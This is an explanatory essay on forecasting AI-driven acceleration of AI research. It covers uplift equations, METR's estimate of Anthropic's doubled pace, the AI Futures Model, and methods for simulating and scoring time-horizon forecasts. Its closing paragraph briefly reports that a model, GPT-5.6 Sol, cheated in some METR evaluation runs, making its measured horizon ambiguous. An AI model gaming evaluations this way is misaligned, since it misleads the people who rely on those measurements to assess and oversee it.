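Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that AI has not reached this point and may never do so. But AI starts to speed up its own development much earlier, as soon as it does a useful share of the research.

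### Adding AI labour to the research equation

In Whitfill and colleagues' main equation, algorithms improve only through experiments. Adding researchers, and the help they get from AI, gives

growth of A = constant × (H × U)^α × E^λ / A^φ

As before, A is the quality of algorithms, E is the compute spent on experiments, and φ measures how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better. H is the number of human researchers, U is the uplift from AI, meaning the factor by which it multiplies the work they get done, and α measures how strongly progress depends on that work. If α is 0.5, a fourfold uplift doubles the growth rate of algorithms. If a shortage of compute for experiments limits research more, so that α is only 0.2, the same uplift raises the growth rate by 32%.

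METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses an equation of this form and makes uplift depend on f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. It assumes that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that only the human ones take time, which gives U = 1/(1 − f). Automating half of the tasks doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and 99% by a hundred. The share rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, and it never reaches 100%. Raising it from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

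The same arithmetic limits the gains from faster coding. One commenter discussing an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that if half of the work isn't coding and can't be skipped, faster coding can at most double the output. Another described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

### When feedback fades and when it accelerates

Suppose that each doubling of A raises the uplift by μ doublings. If the number of researchers and the compute for experiments stay fixed, the equation becomes

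growth of A = constant × A^(αμ − φ)

Better algorithms speed up research through αμ and slow it down through φ. Each doubling of A takes 2^(φ − αμ) times as long as the one before. In the table, μ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| φ (how fast ideas get harder) | α (how much labour matters) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
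| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 3 months | Accelerates |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | Holds steady |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 24 months | Fades |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 6.9 months | Fades slowly |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines the case in the top row. It argues that better software could raise performance a great deal on existing chips, in response to sceptics who often argue that AI could not build better chips fast enough for runaway progress. The bottom row has the same φ but a greater dependence on experiments, so progress slows gradually instead of accelerating. A shortage of compute for experiments can therefore prevent runaway progress even if the finished models don't need better chips to run.

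In practice, companies keep hiring and buying chips. If φ is larger than αμ, growth then settles at

growth of A = (α × growth of H + λ × growth of E) / (φ − αμ)

Without AI labour, the denominator would be φ alone. In the third row, feedback halves the denominator from 1 to 0.5, so algorithms eventually improve twice as fast as they would without it. Feedback that would fade if inputs were fixed therefore changes the rate of improvement when inputs grow, and a forecaster can handle this with a new drift. If αμ is larger than φ, the rate keeps rising and no single drift describes it.

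In METR's simpler model, the feedback from AI speeding up its own development always fades. The largest α in the model's ranges is 0.35, and a doubling of effective compute adds at most 0.67 doublings of uplift, so αμ can't exceed 0.23, which is below the smallest φ, 0.3. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032, because compute and staff keep growing.

These ranges are mostly educated guesses. METR would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026 but thinks this probably isn't feasible, because AI did little research before 2025.

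### The AI Futures Model

The best-known forecasting model of AI speeding up its own development is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts it for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's contribution to research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. It then simulates progress in three stages.

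The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, skills the group calls research taste. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Coding matters less by then because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The pace therefore depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some simulations go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration gradually stops until the company gets more compute.

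METR singles out one of the model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how hard each doubling of the time horizon is compared with the last. At 1, every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute. At 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. METR found that changing this parameter alone could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

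A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much whether AI speeds up its own development. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 125 years of human work takes about 14 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and effective compute grows steadily, with no help from AI in doing the research.

| Difficulty of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 14 doublings |
|---|---|
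| 0.9 | 2.8 years |
| 0.95 | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 5.0 years |
| 1.05 | 7.0 years |
| 1.1 | 10.0 years |

Past data can barely distinguish these values. At 0.95 the first four doublings take 486 days, and at 1.05 they take 565. The 79-day gap is about 0.6 doublings, less than one ordinary yearly shock in the AI baseline, yet the two forecasts end up more than three years apart.

The group's main argument for a value below 1 is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, at which point the horizon has no upper limit. If so, the curve must bend upwards at some point, but the argument doesn't show when. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that people disagree strongly about this, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

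They therefore added two other ways to estimate when it will arrive. Their preferred method extrapolates coding uplift, using the doubling time of the uplift minus 1, so an uplift of 1.5 would rise to 2, then 3, then 5 with each doubling. The other uses revenue, which can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of leading companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes. For example, two companies with revenues of 80 and 20 that grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year have combined growth of 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

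The model's dates have also moved a lot between revisions. Replacing the earlier model in December 2025 pushed the median for full coding automation back by three to five years, mainly because the new one modelled AI's contribution to research differently. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, then gave a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival only after 2085. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median of another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

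### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

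The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The yearly gain therefore grew 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave increases from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

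When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4-fold. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own series is the better guide.

One year of fast growth could also be a jump in level, since a single gain of 14 points on top of the old rate would give the same total for the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, and including them does raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But they could also exaggerate the change if the earlier part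 of the series contains only released models. An unreleased model three months ahead of its public release would add nearly 4 points at the old rate.

The cause is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold increase, then AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If the increase is 1.4-fold, AI alone makes progress 1.3 times as fast.

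Outsiders can't check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to estimate α and φ. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR based that judgement partly on redacted evidence.

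In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future.

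### The uplift needed to double the pace

Doubling the rate of overall progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and compute growth did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, α is 0.5 and the uplift to labour must be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or roughly 4 to 9 times.

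Maintaining the faster pace takes still more uplift, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates the current uplift at 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally. The research equation shows how quickly the required uplift grows. Suppose a company doubles its staff and quadruples its experimental compute every year, with α and λ both at 0.5, and that this was just enough to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, the company needs the following uplift.

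| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 |
| 3 months | 14 |
| 6 months | 30 |
| 12 months | 141 |

An uplift of 12 is enough for two or three months at this pace, which fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. But if uplift stopped rising at 12, growth would soon start to fall back towards the old rate. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with feedback that fades or accelerates. Uplift over the next year would be better evidence of which is happening than the speed-up observed so far.

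The calculation depends heavily on α. When α is 0.35, the top of the range in METR's February model, the initial uplift needed is 14. Near the middle of that range, it is about 80, far more than anyone at Anthropic reports. If the November estimate is right, either labour matters more to research than the February model assumed, or AI helps in ways other than saving labour, such as choosing better experiments.

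### Google DeepMind's report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some of the work with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment.

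Its leaders described the situation differently. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that month that the company was starting on the self-improvement loop, with researchers and models working together on the next version (凤凰网, *布林谈Gemini 4*, 2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal notes that he did not claim the loop runs on its own (*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

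These statements can all be true. AI may write most of the code without changing the overall pace if experiments or human decisions take most of the time. Google may also have sped up between the two dates, but the interview is weak evidence of that because it included no measured growth rate. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of releases need not mean that capability grew faster.

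The report is better evidence because it addresses the overall pace directly, though it too is a company's assessment of itself. If both the report and METR are right, feedback had begun to matter at one leading company but not yet at another. That would help explain why METR's estimate falls when METR includes other developers. A forecast of the frontier depends most on whichever company improves fastest, so the frontier could accelerate even while Google's pace is steady.

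### The AI Futures Project's revised dates

METR's estimate surprised forecasters who already expected fast progress. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project had made its latest forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

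Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded with several new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
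| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the other authors did, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

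The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several use Anthropic's own reports of uplift or automation, and METR's assessment influenced the final forecasts most. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

The earliest date also depends on treating an uncertain estimate as exact. Keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 discards nearly all of the earlier forecast. A Bayesian forecaster would combine the estimate with that forecast, much as the hierarchical model combines a country's record with the world average. The forecaster might start with an estimate of 1.25, which is within Greenblatt's range, and a 4% chance that the speed-up exceeds 1.7. If they treat METR's range of 1.3 to 3 as an 80% interval and attribute 80% of the speed-up to AI, the combined estimate is only about 1.4. If the starting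 distribution is twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, the combined estimate is 1.5.

Lifland and colleagues could reasonably reply that the surprise shows their old model was wrong and deserves little weight. They had not settled on an explanation when they published, and warned that the modeling might contain errors. They also found that adding a second condition, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, moved the February date later. Fitting the path of the acceleration as well as its latest value therefore makes the forecast less extreme.

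### Longer estimates

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. If we treat the two milestones as the same, these figures imply a yearly chance of about 10% until 2029 and about 4% after that. A forecaster would get a similar pattern by giving some weight to feedback that accelerates soon and more to feedback that fades. Erdil's 20% chance of an early explosion is high enough that a forecast meant to cover 90% of outcomes has to include one.

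In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. A forecaster could accept these views and still predict rapid growth in the ECI.

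They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This matters for feedback because METR's doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks, while research also includes deciding which problems are worth working on. If people kept doing a fifth of research tasks, uplift could never exceed 5 under METR's formula. With α at 0.5, AI labour could then make algorithms improve at most about 2.2 times as fast for a given level of staff, compute and existing algorithms.

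## Simulate the forecast and test it

A forecast of the time horizon has to allow for random shocks, an uncertain growth rate, a possible slowdown in compute, interruptions, and AI speeding up its own development. A forecaster can combine these by simulating thousands of possible futures and counting how many end at each level. The baseline's variance formula can't combine them all because it assumes one growth rate and a bell-shaped spread of outcomes.

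### How to run the simulation

1. Draw a growth regime for the whole run, such as constant, slower or faster growth. The chance of each regime is the weight the forecaster gives it.
2. Draw the parameters. In the AI baseline with six yearly steps, the growth rate comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.86 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.7/√6, or 0.29. If compute is in the model, draw the elasticity too.
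3. Draw a path for compute, and decide for each year whether an interruption begins. Multiply compute's departure from its old path by the elasticity to get the effect on the time horizon.
4. Go through the years in order, adding each year's growth and a random shock. If AI speeds up research in the model, use the level reached this year to set next year's growth.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The 500th-lowest result is the 5% quantile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,500th is the 95% quantile. The 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

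For example, one run might draw a starting rate of 2.0 doublings a year and a regime in which the rate halves after two years. Growth over five years is then 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 doublings. If the shocks are +0.4, −0.9, +0.2, +0.7 and −0.6, they sum to −0.2, and the run ends at 6.8 doublings, a 111-fold increase. A two-year loss of new chips would subtract about 2.1 more doublings.

Each run needs to keep its regime. Suppose growth is 0.93, 1.86 or 2.79 doublings a year, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. If the simulation draws a new rate every year, fast and slow years mostly cancel, and the choice of rate adds a standard deviation of only 1.6 doublings over five years. If it draws one rate for the whole run, the choice adds 3.6 doublings. Drawing a new rate every year therefore produces a much narrower interval and leaves out the lasting changes that the simulation is supposed to represent.

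Forecasters can also count the same risk twice, for example by drawing a compute slowdown in step 3 when the slow regime already represents one.

### A five-year forecast with three regimes

At a constant 1.86 doublings a year, the time horizon doubles 9.3 times in five years. If the growth rate halves after year two, the total is 2 × 1.86 + 3 × 0.93 = 6.5 doublings. If the growth rate is 50% higher from the start, the total is about 14.

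The spread differs by regime because an error in the starting rate matters more when growth is fast. With yearly shocks of 0.7 doublings, the standard deviation is 1.9 doublings in the slow regime, 2.1 in the constant regime and 2.7 in the fast regime. Each row of the table combines the three regimes with different illustrative weights. The simulation does not include a separate compute path or interruptions. The last column shows how often the constant-rate interval, 5.8 to 12.8 doublings, would contain the outcome if the weights in that row were right.

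| Weight on halved, constant and faster growth | Median | 90% interval | Coverage of the constant-rate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 9.3 doublings | 5.8 to 12.8 | 90% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 9.3 | 5.3 to 14.4 | 82% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 9.4 | 4.6 to 16.5 | 65% |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 8.0 | 4.1 to 14.2 | 72% |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 11.2 | 5.7 to 17.4 | 59% |

With weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, the median is almost the same as the constant-rate forecast, but the interval is 70% wider. A forecaster who is unsure about the direction of the next change can therefore keep the old central forecast, but the old interval would badly understate the uncertainty, missing about one outcome in three instead of one in ten.

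The median forecast moves when the weights favour either faster or slower growth. Between the last two rows, shifting 40 percentage points of weight from halved growth to faster growth raises the median by 3.2 doublings, or about ninefold. These weights depend on arguments about budgets, reasoning training and AI research, and no data series determines them, so a forecaster should publish several rows of such a table and say which one they believe.

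None of the three regimes includes runaway feedback. If growth starts at 1.86 doublings a year and rises by 30% every year, the total after five years is 16.8 doublings. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from constant growth to this path in the 30–40–30 forecast would raise the top of the interval from 16.5 to about 18 doublings, making the time horizon at that point nearly three times as long.

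The median multiple is safer to report than the average, because a few very fast runs dominate the average. In the 30–40–30 forecast, the median run ends with a time horizon about 670 times as long as at the start, but the average across all runs is about 27,000 times.

The number of runs matters less than the weights. The 5% quantile is typically off by about 0.05 doublings with 10,000 runs, and would be off by about half a doubling with 100.

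### Rolling hindcasts

A rolling hindcast, which Epoch AI used to compare growth curves, shows how well a forecast would have done from a series of past cutoff dates. The data, regime weights, choice of covariates and compute path must all be based only on what people knew at each cutoff. Otherwise the hindcast uses information from after the forecast date, as the ten-year HIV test may have done with its treatment figures.

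A fair hindcast also needs the measurements as they stood at the time, and METR has since revised its own. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the statistical model cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Because the correction was larger for recent models, it also lowered the measured growth rate, so a hindcast from 2025 that uses the corrected series relies on better data than forecasters had then.

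Short hindcasts mainly test the size of the yearly shocks, because uncertainty about the growth rate makes up only 8% of the baseline's variance six months ahead. That share rises to 63% ten years ahead.

### Coverage and proper scores

Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster who gives an interval from zero to infinity nine times out of ten, and an extremely narrow one the tenth time, will have almost exactly 90% coverage but no useful forecasts. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

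For a 90% interval, a standard proper score is

score = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Lower scores are better. With a multiplier of 20, forecasters get the best expected score by setting the top of the interval at the 95% quantile they actually believe. Raising the top by 0.1 doublings always adds 0.1 to the score for width, but reduces the penalty by 2 when the outcome lies well above the interval. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than one in 20. For a 60% interval, the multiplier is 5.

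In the five-year example, the constant-rate interval is 7.0 doublings wide and the 30–40–30 interval is 11.9 wide. If the outcome is 9 doublings, each interval's score equals its width, so the constant-rate forecast has the better (lower) score. If the outcome is 14, the constant-rate forecast scores 31 and the 30–40–30 forecast still scores 11.9.

The wider interval worsens the average score by about 3.4 points if the growth rate is constant, and improves it by about 6.5 if the 30–40–30 weights are right. A single outcome is a poor guide to which method is better, because the constant-rate forecast scores better whenever the outcome falls inside its interval.

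For forecasts that give a probability to each of several outcomes, the logarithmic score is simpler. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened, and higher is better. It heavily penalizes forecasts that were nearly certain and wrong. Someone who gave the actual outcome a 1% probability scores −4.6, while someone who gave it 50% scores −0.7.

Different proper scores can rank forecasts differently, so it helps to use more than one. Nguyen and Fithian used 12 measures to compare ways of estimating time horizons. A version in which all AI systems share one slope beat METR's original method on 11 of them. They scored predictions of whether a system would succeed at held-out tasks. The result therefore supports using the shared slope to measure time horizons, but it doesn't test forecasts of how those horizons will grow.

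Every score also needs to be compared with a baseline. If lower scores are better and a forecast scores 12 where the constant-rate forecast scores 9 on the same outcomes, the extra regimes or covariates made the forecast worse.

### What a short series shows about ten-year forecasts

METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019, so it contains no ten-year change. The longer record for training compute, from 2010 to 2026, contains seven ten-year windows, one starting in each year from 2010 to 2016. But all seven include the years from 2016 to 2020, so a single event in those years would affect every window.

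If yearly shocks are independent, the changes over two ten-year windows that start k years apart have a correlation of 1 − k/10. Adding up the correlations between all pairs of the seven windows, including each window with itself, gives 37.8. For estimating the average error, the seven windows are therefore worth

7² / 37.8 = 1.3 independent windows

A real hindcast allows even fewer tests, because it needs earlier data to fit the trend. Using the years from 2010 to 2016 for fitting would leave only one ten-year test.

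One success in that test is only weak evidence that the method is well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks it equally likely that the method's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time or 50% of the time. If the outcome falls inside the interval, the probability that the true coverage is 90% rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%.

Even ten independent tests would leave considerable doubt about a method's coverage. If its intervals had a true coverage of only 70%, they would still contain at least eight of ten outcomes 38% of the time. Collecting ten non-overlapping ten-year windows would also take a century. More AI series would add little, because they share one history.

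So nobody can establish the ten-year coverage of an AI forecast from AI data. A forecaster can test the method on other technologies with long records, such as the 53 in Farmer and Lafond's study, then argue that AI is similar enough to them. Short-range forecasting skill is not a good substitute for this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament on existential risks, forecasters' accuracy on questions that have since resolved had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

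### Forecasts from 2022

The same tournament produced some of the oldest scored forecasts of AI progress. Its participants were 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on earlier questions. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred: three benchmark scores, and AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

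| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average logarithmic score | −2.6 | −1.6 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did clearly better. The one-point gap in average score means the experts typically gave the outcome almost three times as much probability. But four related questions about one period of fast progress are not strong evidence about either group's general skill. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

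The forecasters were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The low AI forecasts therefore don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple baselines. A careful forecaster may have a better chance of beating these baselines on a fast-moving quantity like the time horizon.

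### Forecasts for 2025

A survey asked 421 people, many of them early in their careers in AI, to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. The table gives results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 corresponds to a strong human solution.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
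| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

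The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, with two clear underestimates and one overestimate. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% shortly after the survey opened. Measured on the logistic scale, which allows for the ceiling at 100%, the best score then rose only about half as much as forecasters expected. Growth slowed at the point where some of them had expected it to be fast. They had argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve.

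The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. About half of that error came from an out-of-date starting value, and the other half came from the growth rate. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the combined figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, which is 1.36 times as high. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold from the corrected one. Over one year, an out-of-date starting value can therefore cause as much error as a serious mistake in the growth rate, though its share of the error shrinks as the forecast gets longer.

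Some forecasts for the same year were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year, but it reached only 74.5%. The group calculates in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

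That figure depends on how the group combined its predictions. It averaged within categories first so that compute, with 7 of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The scenario also did better on some quantities than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The grade for time horizons shows why a forecaster should archive the exact forecast. Progress in the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the model's central path, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on the graph the group had published, which contained an error. A critic could fairly grade the forecast against either path, since readers saw the graph.

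Ten months later, in November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic put AI's contribution to research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR measured the pace of progress at one company, which isn't quite the same quantity, but a forecast that gets the shape of the curve wrong can be too fast one year and too slow the next.

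The choice of outcome used to test a forecast can also change whether the forecast passes. Naam calculates that the horizons in *AI 2027* at 80% success are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work. *AI 2027* based its horizons on benchmark tasks, so the gap is better evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate usefulness at work than that the benchmark forecast was wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt also described a fast case for 2025 that didn't happen. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that large increases in reinforcement learning could bring an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes. That was 1.8 doublings short, or about one year of growth at the long-run rate. Greenblatt took the fast case seriously but didn't make it a central forecast, so it would be unfair to score it as one.

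Predictions without probabilities are the hardest to learn from. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. For 2025 it recorded 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. The 53% hit rate for 2018 to 2024 would be poor for forecasts made with 90% confidence and impressive for bold guesses, but without probabilities readers can't tell which these were. The publishers also grade their own predictions, though they print a reason for each grade.

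### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra placed third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median a little in case growth had sped up.

By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. That guess can't determine the forecast's score, but we can calculate what the score would be whether the guess proves right or wrong. The table uses the score for 60% intervals, with distances in doublings. It also includes two forecasts that start from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, one at the constant baseline rate and one at the combined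 rate of 3.4 doublings a year, which gave weight to the faster growth since GPT-4o.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Median | 60% interval | Score if the outcome is 24 hours | Score if it is 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | 15 to 40 hours | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Constant rate | 22 hours | 14 to 35 hours | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| Combined rate | 72 hours | 42 to 123 hours | 5.6 | 1.5 |

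Cotra's range is almost the same as the constant-rate range, so if it fails, Cotra probably gave too little weight to a change in the growth rate. The combined rate uses only data that METR had published by the end of January 2026, but someone who knew what happened next chose how much weight to give recent growth. The result shows that this forecast was possible at the time, but doesn't prove that a forecaster would have made it.

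The prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) made a similar forecast for the longest 50% time horizon of any model released by the end of August 2026. The table below shows its probabilities next to a constant-rate forecast that starts from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

| Longest time horizon | Market | Constant rate from GPT-5 | Market's logarithmic score if this happens |
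|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 16% | 23% | −1.8 |
| 6 to 8 hours | 28% | 19% | −1.3 |
| 8 to 12 hours | 25% | 29% | −1.4 |
| 12 to 16 hours | 17% | 15% | −1.8 |
| 16 to 24 hours | 11% | 11% | −2.2 |
| 24 hours or more | 4% | 4% | −3.2 |

Both forecasts put about 15% on a horizon of 16 hours or more. A forecast that spread the probability evenly over the six ranges would score −1.8 whatever happened, so the market would score worse than that if the horizon reached 16 hours. Opus 4.6 reached the border between the third and fourth ranges in February, with six months left.

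The measurement then became ambiguous. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the result is about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR excludes them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

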